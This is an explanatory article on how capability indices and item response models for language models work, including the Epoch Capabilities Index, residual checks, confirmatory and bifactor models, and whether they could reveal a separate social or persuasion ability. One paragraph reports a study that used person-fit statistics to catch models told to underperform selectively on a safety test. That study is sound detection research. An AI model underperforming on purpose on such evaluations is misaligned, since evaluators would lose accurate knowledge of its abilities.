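Scores near the top of a benchmark still give imprecise estimates of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, which uses a simplified version of the index, estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's capability to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. The new method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99% means a capability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% means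 69 points above. The index is therefore likely to be sensitive to the replacement value, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that it is.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates the models' capabilities from that domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

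These indices show differences that the general one averages away. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the general index, it scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record.

Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on each of its domain scales, so those two models match their general scores in every domain by definition. If both were worse at negotiating than their general capability would suggest, a social index built this way would hide that weakness and make models with ordinary negotiating skill look unusually good. Fixing the two scores also makes every domain seem to improve at the overall pace. Comparisons between newer models would still be informative.

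Developers can build their own versions of the scale. The online notes *Epoch AI* describe one that Anthropic adapted for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal and public data, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared with Epoch AI's. A developer with that many private tests could include social ones, but outsiders can't tell from a single score whether it has.

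### Which benchmarks the index contains

Ho and colleagues list 39 benchmarks, one more than the number they report fitting. The table groups them by what they mainly test.

| Main subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K |
| Science and general knowledge | GPQA Diamond, MMLU, ScienceQA, OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge, TriviaQA |
| Code, engineering and security | SWE-bench Verified, Aider polyglot, GSO-Bench, Terminal Bench, CadEval, WeirdML, Cybench |
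| Language, common sense and mixed reasoning | Adversarial NLI, CommonSenseQA 2, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, SuperGLUE, WinoGrande, BIG-Bench Hard, SimpleBench, LiveBench |
| Computer use, research and games | OSWorld, OSUniverse, The Agent Company, DeepResearch Bench, Balrog, Factorio |
| Images, video and visual puzzles | GeoBench, VideoMME, Visual Physics Comprehension Test, ARC-AGI |
| Fiction | Fiction.LiveBench, Lech Mazur Writing |

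None of these benchmarks is designed to test persuasion, negotiation or the understanding of emotions, though a few involve related skills. The Agent Company places a model in a simulated workplace where some tasks require asking simulated colleagues for information, but the score is the share of tasks completed. Lech Mazur Writing grades short stories, which may need believable characters to be good. BIG-Bench Hard includes a set of questions about sarcasm among its many tasks.

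Even these traces are mostly lost before the fitting begins, because Ho and colleagues generally average the scores when a benchmark has several parts. A model that did unusually well on the sarcasm questions in BIG-Bench Hard would get a slightly higher average, but nobody could tell why from the average used in the index.

The index has changed a little since the paper and includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Persuasion and negotiation seem economically valuable, since sales and management depend on them. But few developers report results on social tests, and a benchmark without enough overlapping results can't be linked to the others.

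Score format is another obstacle. The formula works only with results between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that use Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their wins and losses against one another. Contests are a natural way to test negotiation or debate, and they often produce such ratings. Test designers could avoid this problem by reporting how often each model succeeds against the same fixed set of opponents.

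Epoch AI has filled such a gap in cybersecurity. Its general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it gathered about fifteen to judge how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was. Its current cybersecurity index adds 34 to the general set and fits all the benchmarks together. The same procedure would work for social benchmarks if enough models had been tested on them. Epoch AI requires only two usable results in a domain to give a model a score for it, although two would be weak evidence of a broad social ability.

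### Weights chosen by people and weights estimated from data

Many indices don't use a statistical model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of ten tests, with weights it chooses itself. It has also released indices for fields such as law, finance and healthcare. These weight skills by how often they come up in the field, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Claude Fable 5 led all of these field indices when they were released, but the ranking below the top few models varied by field.

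An average of this kind is easy to understand, and its designers can choose how much each subject counts. If they gave a negotiation test a fifth of the weight, a model that scored 30 points higher on it would gain 6 points overall, whether or not negotiation was related to the other tests.

In a fitted index, the effect of one unusually high score depends on that benchmark's slope. Suppose a model has ten scores near the middle of the range. Nine match the predictions exactly, and the tenth, for negotiation, is 30 points higher than predicted. If all the slopes are equal, the least-squares method that Ho and colleagues used raises the model's capability estimate enough to add about 3 points to its expected score on each of the other benchmarks. If the negotiation benchmark has half the slope of the others, the gain is about 1.6 points. The benchmarks that differ most from the rest tend to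 have shallow slopes, so they affect the capability estimate least.

An average with hand-chosen weights compares models fairly only if every model is run on every benchmark, which gets expensive. Its meaning also changes whenever the designers replace a benchmark that has become too easy. A fitted scale can add new benchmarks and keep old ones, provided that enough models have scores on both.

The best argument for a single number is that it can track progress over a period that no single benchmark covers. Epoch AI used it to estimate that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to look for sudden accelerations and found that the pace of progress nearly doubled from about April 2024. They advise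 caution, because their detector also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

A single number is much less useful to someone who wants to know about a particular ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Developers can also raise a score by training for the benchmarks in the index, which makes the score a less reliable guide to abilities those benchmarks don't test.

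Ho and colleagues suggest that future work try versions with several abilities. A separate analysis of nearly the same data had already found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness". *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four scores.

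## What a one-ability model does with a second ability

Suppose language models differ in two abilities, general capability and social skill, and an evaluator fits a one-ability model to their results. The fit produces one ability estimate per language model, which cannot show whether a second ability exists. The residuals can show signs of one if the evaluation includes several social tests.

An example with simple numbers shows why. Let g be a language model's general ability and s its social ability, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across language models. Their correlation is r. When r is close to 1, the models with high g are also the ones with high s, and there is hardly anything separate to find. The battery contains 18 technical tests, which load 0.9 on g, and one or two social tests, which load 0.9 on s:

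technical score = 0.9g + noise

social score = 0.9s + noise

The scores are standardized too, so the noise in each has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and it is unrelated to the noise in any other score. With so many technical tests, the single factor that best explains the correlations is almost exactly g.

### How a social test looks on a general scale

Social ability has a part that general ability predicts and a part that it doesn't:

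s = rg + √(1 − r²)u

Here u is the social skill that is unrelated to g, again standardized. Two language models with the same g can differ in s only through u, so u is what an evaluator looking for a social dimension wants to find. Substituting this into the social score gives

social score = 0.9rg + 0.9√(1 − r²)u + noise

The single factor accounts only for the first term, so the social test appears to load 0.9r on it. If r is 0.3, the apparent loading is 0.27, and the residual has a variance of 0.93, of which 0.74 comes from u and 0.19 from noise. A poor test of general ability, with the same loading and a noise variance of 0.93, would have the same correlation with each technical test as the social test does. The social test therefore looks like a noisy test of general ability, although it measures social skill as precisely as the technical tests measure g.

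Right-or-wrong questions behave in the same way. If a question has discrimination a on s, averaging its pass probability over all values of u gives a flatter curve against g, with a discrimination of about

ar / √(1 + a²(1 − r²)/2.89)

The constant 2.89 is 1.7 squared and comes from approximating the logistic curve by a normal one. A social question with a = 2 has a discrimination of 0.40 on the general scale if r is 0.3, and 1.60 if r is 0.9.

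With only one social test in the battery, no analysis of the correlations can separate u from noise. Running the test again would help a little, because random noise would change and u would not. But a residual that stays the same across runs could also come from the test's format or its grader.

But with a second social test, the two social tests correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because both measure s. The one-ability model predicts a correlation of only 0.81r², the product of their apparent loadings. It leaves the remaining covariance, 0.81(1 − r²), unexplained.

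| r | Apparent loading of each social test | Predicted correlation between them | Unexplained covariance | Correlation of their residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The residual correlation in the last column falls more slowly than the covariance because the residuals are small at high r. This slower fall depends on precise tests. If each social test loaded only 0.5 on s, as a single question might, the residual correlation would be 0.23 at r = 0.3 and 0.06 at r = 0.9. Whole benchmarks are therefore better than single questions for detecting a social ability that is highly correlated with general capability.

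### The reference composite

The factor in this example is close to g only because most of the tests are technical. In general, a one-ability model fitted to two abilities estimates a weighted blend of them, which psychometricians call the reference composite. *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, by Liao, Bolt and Kim, explains that the weights depend on how strongly the items discriminate on each ability.

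Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, give a formula for the blend, which Wang derived in 1985. The items' discriminations go into a matrix A, with a row for each item and a column for each ability. A second matrix, L, is a kind of square root of the abilities' covariance matrix. The composite points along the leading eigenvector of L′A′AL, the direction in which the items together spread the test-takers out most. For batteries of 20 equally good tests and r = 0.3, the formula gives these results:

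| Technical tests | Social tests | Correlation of the composite with g | Correlation of the composite with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.999 |

A battery made mostly of social tests reverses the result. The single factor is then almost exactly social ability, s, each technical test appears to load about 0.27 on it, and mathematics looks like a noisy measure of social skill. The method does not favour technical ability, so a developer who calls the single factor "general capability" is relying on the choice of tests. That choice matters less when the two abilities are closely related. When they correlate at r = 0.9, the composite correlates above 0.9 with both in all five batteries.

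MMLU is a real example of a lopsided mix, since 77.55% of its questions are on subjects outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) compares rankings of 1,000 language models. The overall ranking agreed more closely with the non-STEM ranking (a weighted rank correlation of 0.989) than with the STEM one (0.963). With equal numbers of STEM and non-STEM questions, the non-STEM figure fell to 0.976, so the number of questions explains about half of the gap. The remaining difference is small, as expected if the two abilities correlate at 0.965, as Paquin and Jain estimate.

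The blend also depends on who takes the test. Ackerman and Ma describe mathematics problems written as stories at a fourth-grade reading level. Among fourth graders, some of whom can't read that well, the answers reflect both reading and mathematics. Among fifth graders who all read well enough, the same problems mainly measure mathematics. A set of language models that differ greatly in general capability and only slightly in social skill would likewise move the composite closer to g.

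The weights can change along the scale. Liao and colleagues simulated 10,000 test-takers answering 20 items on one ability and 20 harder items on another, then fitted a one-ability model. When the abilities were correlated at 0.3 and the two sets of items differed greatly in difficulty, the weights in the lower half of the scale were 0.64 for the ability with easy items and 0.43 for the one with hard items. In the upper half they were 0.42 and 0.65. If a battery's social questions were easy and its technical ones hard, score differences would mostly reflect social skill among weak language models and technical skill among strong ones.

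### Looking for a pattern in the residuals

Tests can all correlate positively even when they measure more than one ability. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that correlations should be positive if the total score contains all the information about ability, which also implies that there is only one ability. They use negative correlations to find faulty questions. But they also show that correlations stay positive under several abilities when those abilities are positively related and no item penalises any of them. In the example, technical and social tests correlate at 0.81r, or 0.24 when r is 0.3, so checking for negative correlations would miss the social ability.

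Residuals are more revealing because they exclude what the single factor explains. Wendy Yen proposed the most widely used statistic based on residuals, Q3, in 1984. It is the correlation between two items' residuals across all test-takers, and the evaluator computes it for every pair of items. If one ability explains everything, the correlations should be close to zero.

Residual correlations between items are usually slightly negative, because the ability estimate comes from the same answers as the residuals. A lucky pass on one item raises the estimate, which raises the predictions for the other items and lowers their residuals. Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, a software help page, gives Yen's correction, which adds 1/(L − 1) for a test of L items, or about 0.05 for 20 items.

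There is no universal cut-off for residual correlations. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) report in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* that researchers have used values from 0.1 to 0.7. They simulated tests with no real dependence between items and found that a residual correlation more than 0.2 above the average would usually indicate a problem. Their smallest simulated group had 200 people, and the cut-offs rose as groups got smaller, so an evaluator with a few dozen language models would need a higher cut-off. They recommend simulating many response matrices from the fitted one-ability model to see how large the residual correlations get by chance.

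They applied this to teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine signs of hyperactivity. The residuals for "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn" correlated at 0.34, while the largest correlation in a simulated data set exceeded 0.19 only 5% of the time. For a pair chosen before looking at the data, the 5% limit was about 0.06. An evaluator who decides in advance which tests count as social can therefore detect a much weaker residual correlation than one who searches every pair.

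The pattern of residual correlations depends on the mix of tests. With 18 technical tests and two social ones, only the two social tests have a large residual correlation with each other. With ten of each and r = 0.3, the composite lies halfway between the two abilities. A language model that is unusually good with people then does better than predicted on all the social tests and worse on all the technical ones, and the residual covariance is about 0.28 within each group of tests and −0.28 between the groups. Some indices, including polyDETECT (described in *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, 2025), use the signs of such correlations to sort items into groups.

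Evaluators can also run a principal component analysis of the residuals, which looks for the strongest pattern that many items share. *Measurement of critical health literacy in primary school pupils*, a validation of a Polish school test, uses the common rule that the first component's eigenvalue, a measure of its strength, should be below 1.5 if there is only one dimension. In the example, two social tests give an eigenvalue of 1.80 when r is 0.3, but only 1.45, which is under the limit, when r is 0.9. Adding a third social test raises the 1.45 to 1.90. With few language models, however, chance alone can push the eigenvalue above 1.5.

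### Item fit, person fit and overall fit

Item-fit statistics compare the answers to an item with its fitted curve. Two common statistics, infit and outfit, average the squared residuals after scaling them so that the expected value is 1, and the Polish study accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5. These statistics can expose a social item under the Rasch model, which assumes that every item discriminates equally, because the item's real curve against g is flatter than the fitted one. The two-parameter model can fit a flatter curve by giving the item a low discrimination, so most of the misfit disappears. A subtler error in the shape of the curve remains, which Liao and colleagues found when items measuring different abilities differed in difficulty.

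An item that fits badly may also be faulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four kinds of bad item: those with wrong answer keys, bad grading, ambiguity, or "construct misalignment", meaning that the item requires skills outside the intended ability. Removing misaligned items makes sense for a mathematics test, but in a broad battery it could remove a lone social item, just as selecting the most informative items can.

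Person-fit statistics apply the same idea to one test-taker. The statistic l_z compares the probability of a language model's whole pattern of answers with what its estimated ability predicts. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a low value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to catch language models that they had told to be extra cautious on only some of the items in a safety test. They flagged any run below the 10th percentile for ordinary models and caught at least 80% of such cases. A language model could also get a low l_z because it passed hard social questions and failed easy technical ones, or because it had seen the hard questions in training. A low value is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model rather than evidence of a social ability.

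Overall fit statistics summarise misfit across the whole battery, so they can look acceptable even when a one-factor model misses a second ability. Twenty tests form 190 pairs. With two social tests and r = 0.3, a single factor equal to g predicts 189 of the correlations correctly but misses the one between the two social tests by 0.74. The root-mean-square error over all the pairs is only 0.05, and researchers commonly accept up to 0.08. The misfit is much easier to detect when several abilities each have their own tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation across eight safety benchmarks, with an RMSEA of 0.32. RMSEA measures misfit, taking the number of parameters into account, and values above about 0.1 usually count as poor.

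An evaluator could instead fit a two-ability model and see whether it does better. The two-ability model will always fit the existing data at least as well, so the evaluator needs to know how much improvement to expect by chance. *Item Response Theory* (2021) warns that the usual chi-squared distribution is wrong for this comparison, because the one-ability model lies at an irregular point of the larger model. Paquin and Jain avoided the problem by hiding 5% of the answers and predicting them. A model with separate STEM and non-STEM abilities predicted the hidden answers better than a one-ability model, even though the two abilities were almost the same. In the worked example, r = 0.965 would leave an unexplained covariance of only 0.06.

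Even a clear residual correlation does not show what caused it. Christensen and colleagues point out that two items can depend on each other directly. For example, "leaves seat" and "runs about" had correlated residuals in the Danish ratings, and a child has to leave the seat in order to run about. Two social benchmarks with the same format or the same grader could produce a similar correlation without a shared social ability.

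The response matrix may not be enough to determine whether there is a second ability. *Projection of multidimensional count data IRT models and their empirical indistinguishability* (Sabel, Holling and Doebler, 2026) builds on a 2010 result by Ip. For any model with several abilities, there is a model with one ability and dependent items that implies exactly the same averages and covariances. In the example, "language models differ in g and s" and "language models differ in g, and the social tests depend on each other" are two such descriptions. An ordinary one-ability model matches neither, because it treats the two social tests as independent evidence about g. Sabel and colleagues note that it therefore understates the standard error of the ability estimate.

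## How multidimensional models estimate several abilities at once

A one-ability model can only leave signs of a social ability in its residuals. Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) can represent that ability directly, because it gives each language model several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and gives each item a loading on every one of them. In the standard version, set out in *Item Response Theory*, the chance of passing depends on a weighted sum:

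P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)))

The loadings a₁ and a₂ replace the single discrimination, and d sets how easy the item is for a model of average ability.

Suppose an item asks a language model to explain a software fault to an angry customer, which takes both technical ability (θ₁) and social ability (θ₂). Both loadings are 1 and d is −1. A model with a technical ability of 2 and a social ability of 0 has a sum of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so it passes with probability 0.73. A model with these scores swapped has the same chance, and so does a model with 1 on each. Statisticians call this form compensatory because a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in the other.

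Some tasks don't work like that. If a model can't find the fault, tact won't help it explain the fault correctly. Park, Cornillie and colleagues (2019), in *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth*, set the compensatory formula beside a non-compensatory one, in which each ability has its own curve and the item multiplies them:

P = [1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(θ₁ − b)))] × [1 / (1 + exp(−a₂(θ₂ − b)))]

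With both loadings at 1 and b at 0, the two formulas give these chances of passing:

| Technical ability | Social ability | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Under the non-compensatory formula, a model with a social ability of 0 can never pass more than half the time, however good it is technically. This formula seems to describe many social tasks better, such as negotiating over a contract that the model also has to understand. It is also harder to fit, because a fail doesn't show which ability was missing. Researchers tried it when building a four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimates never converged. An intermediate form converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse than the compensatory one.

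Assuming one ability when there are several can make predictions much less accurate. Park and colleagues simulated 250 learners who each answered 200 items drawing on three abilities. They measured predictions by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A rating system that tracked one ability per learner scored about 0.53, and one that tracked all three scored about 0.80. However, the simulated abilities correlated at 0.5 at most, and separating abilities helps less the more closely they correlate.

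### Why an axis has no name of its own

The fitting procedure returns a column of numbers for each ability, and a person has to decide what each column means by looking at which items load on it. But many different sets of columns fit the answers equally well.

Take a technical item that loads 2 on technical ability only and a social item that loads 2 on social ability only, with d = 0 for both. An analyst could describe the same models by two other numbers: the sum of their technical and social abilities and the difference between them, each divided by √2 to keep the variance at 1. This amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees (and flipping one of them). If the loadings change to match, nothing else does:

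| | Technical and social axes | Sum and difference axes |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of the technical item | 2 and 0 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Loadings of the social item | 0 and 2 | 1.41 and −1.41 |
| Abilities of one language model | 1 and 0.5 | 1.06 and 0.35 |
| Its weighted sum on the technical item | 2 | 2 |
| Its weighted sum on the social item | 1 | 1 |

Both descriptions give the model a 0.88 probability of passing the technical item and a 0.73 probability of passing the social item. An analyst would report a social axis after seeing the left-hand column, but after seeing the right-hand column would probably report a general ability and a second axis contrasting technical with social items, and might say that no social axis had appeared.

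A list of axis names is therefore poor evidence for or against a social dimension. Comparing the social items' loadings with those of the other items is better, because rotating the axes doesn't change whether one item's loadings are a multiple of another's. If every social item's loadings were a multiple of the technical item's, which is not the case in the example, both kinds of item would measure the same thing.

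*Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) states that an analyst can multiply the abilities by any invertible matrix H that keeps each ability's variance at 1, and the loadings by the transposed inverse of H, without changing any prediction. The new abilities may be correlated even if the old ones were not, so the model's fit alone doesn't determine the correlation between technical and social ability.

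Analysts usually choose the rotation that brings as many loadings as possible close to zero. In the example, this rule gives the technical and social axes. The rule depends on most items drawing on only a few of the abilities, which is a reasonable assumption for school subjects but a less safe one for social tests if nearly all of them also require a lot of reasoning.

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable unnamed axes are. Using the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 items from five benchmarks, they repeatedly trained a neural network that estimates hundreds of abilities for each model. The models' values on a given axis had a correlation of about zero between runs. Rotating one run to match the other as closely as possible raised the average correlation to 0.43 with 232 abilities, but only to 0.10 with 1,024. Arbitrary rotation therefore explains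 only part of the instability, and the answers probably can't determine that many abilities. The network still predicted individual answers well, with an AUC of about 0.81 for items it had seen in training, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that any single axis is meaningful.

### Fixing the axes in advance

An exploratory model estimates all the loadings freely, and the analyst interprets them afterwards. In a confirmatory model, the analyst specifies beforehand which items need which abilities and sets all the other loadings to zero. Analysts usually record these decisions in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each ability, where 1 means that the item measures the ability and 0 means that it doesn't. If the zeros are well placed, the solution can't be rotated, because rotation would produce nonzero loadings where the table has zeros. The analyst also names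 the axes before fitting the model.

Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list the skills that each question requires, then grouped the 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. With these labels fixed, the ability estimates from different runs correlated at 0.96. Three annotators checked 780 pairings of a skill with a question, and a majority accepted 84% of them. This acceptance rate is more informative than the correlation, because a fixed set of poor labels would probably give stable estimates too. The 100-skill model was worse at predicting new answers to familiar questions than an ordinary one-ability model with its own difficulty and discrimination for each item, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.86.

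*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a Q-matrix to split mathematics into 35 abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra and geometry, and others are processes, such as extracting information, checking for errors and solving problems in several steps. A language model proposed the abilities and matched them to items. Experts reviewed the full list and spot-checked a tenth of the matches. The researchers then used three mathematics benchmarks to estimate an ability profile for each of 41 language models. In their neural version of MIRT, the chance of passing an item depends only on the abilities in its row of the Q-matrix, and a higher ability never lowers that chance.

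The profiles predicted answers to unseen items with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.89 within a benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.86 for items from a different benchmark. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the estimate correlated above 0.7 with accuracy on the matching items in at least two benchmarks. Most of the abilities with weak correlations had fewer than ten items, so a social score based on a handful of questions in a large test may be unreliable.

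A harder check compares estimates of the same ability from different benchmarks. Nineteen abilities had more than ten items in all three benchmarks, and 14 of those correlated above 0.5 in every pairing. The median correlation across all pairings was 0.66. This agreement is decent, but the scores would also agree across benchmarks if all 35 were noisy measures of a single mathematical ability. To show that algebra and geometry are separate, a model's algebra score on one benchmark would have to predict its algebra score on another better than its geometry score does. With only 41 models, it would be surprising if all 35 abilities could be told apart.

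Paquin and Jain's confirmatory audit of MMLU estimates only two abilities for each of 1,000 language models. The 3,153 items from 19 STEM subjects load only on the first ability, and the 10,889 items from 38 other subjects load only on the second. The correlation between the two abilities is left free. MMLU's designers had already separated the STEM subjects from the others, so Paquin and Jain could not adjust the division to suit their results. They prefer a confirmatory design because they consider the dimensions of an exploratory model a product of the analysis, not a hypothesis that data can reject.

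A correlation of 1 would have refuted the hypothesis that STEM and non-STEM abilities are separate. The estimate was very close, at 0.965, but the analysis gave almost no probability to values above 0.99. A cruder check, which compared STEM and non-STEM scores at equal test lengths and corrected for noise, gave 0.977. The two-ability version predicted hidden answers better by more than eight standard errors, but it raised the probability of each actual answer by an average of only about 0.03% across some 700,000 hidden answers. With 14 million answers, a researcher can detect a separation far too small to matter for most models.

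The distinction between STEM and non-STEM ability does matter for a few models. About five in six had nearly equal abilities in the two, within a quarter of a standard deviation. The models that were notably better at STEM were tuned for reasoning, and Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability. A social ability could follow the same pattern, correlating closely with general capability across all models even though a few specially trained models were exceptions. Someone worried about persuasive models would care more about those exceptions than about the correlation.

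The labels in a confirmatory model are only the analyst's best guess. Paquin and Jain point out that college biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic counts as non-STEM but requires chains of inference. If the real division is between reasoning and recall, mislabelled subjects make the two groups look more alike than the underlying abilities are. Labelling a test "social" because it contains characters and conversations could likewise make a social ability harder to distinguish from other abilities.

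A confirmatory model returns a score for every ability the analyst names, whether or not the ability is distinct, so if some items are labelled social, every language model will get a social score. Evidence that the social ability is separate has to come from elsewhere, such as a correlation with the other abilities that is clearly below 1, or better predictions of hidden answers than a model without a social ability makes.

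### One general ability and several specific ones

If most tests correlate with one another, an analyst may want to separate what they share from what is peculiar to each group. A bifactor model does this. As *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* describes it, every test loads on a general factor and also on one factor for its own group. In the usual version, the group factors are uncorrelated with the general factor and with each other. For an item in group k, the weighted sum becomes

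a₀g + aₖfₖ + d

where g is the general ability and fₖ is the ability specific to the group.

This closely matches the definition of a social dimension. In the earlier example, the specific factor of the social tests would be u, the part of social ability that general ability doesn't predict. If social and general ability correlate at 0.3, each social test loads 0.27 on the general factor and 0.86 on the specific one. If they correlate at 0.9, the loadings are 0.81 and 0.39.

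The meaning of the specific factor depends on the choice of groups. Researchers usually make each benchmark its own group, so the specific factor also reflects the benchmark's question format, topic and grading method. A social factor would therefore require a group of several different social tests.

In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared the bifactor model with five alternatives on more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They repeatedly sampled items from six benchmarks, fitted each model, and tested it on answers not used in the fitting. A lower RMSEA means a better fit, and the last column gives the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual answer.

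| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six freely correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

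The bifactor model had the lowest error and tied for the highest AUC. A model with a single general ability did not do much worse, so the specific abilities bring a real but fairly small improvement on these benchmarks. The most flexible structure had the best fit by RMSEA but predicted poorly, which is typical of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues also found that all six structures left some correlation between items' residuals. Many of the 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

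*Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) loosens the bifactor model. It treats a language model's ability on a benchmark as its general ability plus an offset for that benchmark, and estimates how the offsets correlate across language models. With 70 language models and five benchmarks, adding structure of this kind reduced prediction error by up to 10%. If the data included several social benchmarks, a social dimension would appear as a positive correlation among their offsets, without anyone having grouped them beforehand. The method pulls every offset towards zero unless the answers strongly support a larger one, so it would understate an unusual social talent if the language model had answered only a few social items.

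Another variant, from Krumdick and colleagues, has a general ability and two extra abilities that aren't tied to particular tasks and can each affect answers on many benchmarks. They fit the model partly by how well the general ability alone predicts the answers, which keeps the extra abilities from displacing the general one when data are scarce. The drawback is that the two extra abilities have no names, as in any exploratory model.

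### Four axes from a nearly empty table

The studies above had an answer from nearly every model to nearly every item. The data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index have far more gaps. In September 2026, a group of researchers outside Epoch AI published a version of the index with four axes instead of one. They used the compensatory formula on whole-benchmark scores, required all the loadings to be positive, and added nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. They wanted more axes partly because no single ranking can fit both the human and the model results. Most people do very well on visual puzzles that many language models fail, but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions that many models pass.

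Only 6% of the table was filled, so the fit had to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker. Requiring positive loadings excludes some rotations, including the one above that gave the social item a loading of −1.41, but repeated runs on the same data still produced two different sets of axes.

The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists, and committees at least as good as their members, on every axis. The runs still gave different results. Next, they also assumed that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before, with larger improvements after longer gaps. With both assumptions, the runs produced the same axes, though four of the ten still placed the human tiers and 18 older or smaller models differently on one axis. With three axes, the results again differed between runs.

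The researchers named each of the four axes after the benchmarks that load almost only on it, and none of the axes is social. Visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI define "Fluid Intelligence". Graduate-level science questions and FrontierMath define "Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning", and long practical tasks such as fixing software define "Agentic Capabilities". Older question-answering tests define the fourth axis, "Legacy QA".

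The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version, and somewhat better than a four-axis version without the ordering assumptions. Some of the gain over one axis probably comes from differences between people and language models, which a single axis handles badly, rather than from differences among the language models.

The Legacy QA axis shows how an axis can arise from the way data were collected. Developers have run the tests that define it only on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the newest models have no scores on them. The researchers therefore treat the results on this axis as partly an artefact and leave it out of their forecasts. Social benchmarks run on only one generation of models could produce an equally doubtful social axis.

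The benchmarks in the table are very unlikely to have produced a genuine social axis. The tests that define the axes, and those for which the researchers give human scores, cover puzzles, science, mathematics, law, finance, common sense, computer use and software. As in the one-ability index, none of them tests persuasion, negotiation or emotion recognition, and any social skill that the agentic tasks require would be mixed into the agentic axis. Epoch AI's recent additions would not have changed this much. Nine benchmarks that it began tracking in June 2026 cover agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

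Adding one social benchmark would probably not have been enough either. As with a one-ability model, the fitted model could account for that benchmark's unusual scores as noise, so the table would have needed several social benchmarks.

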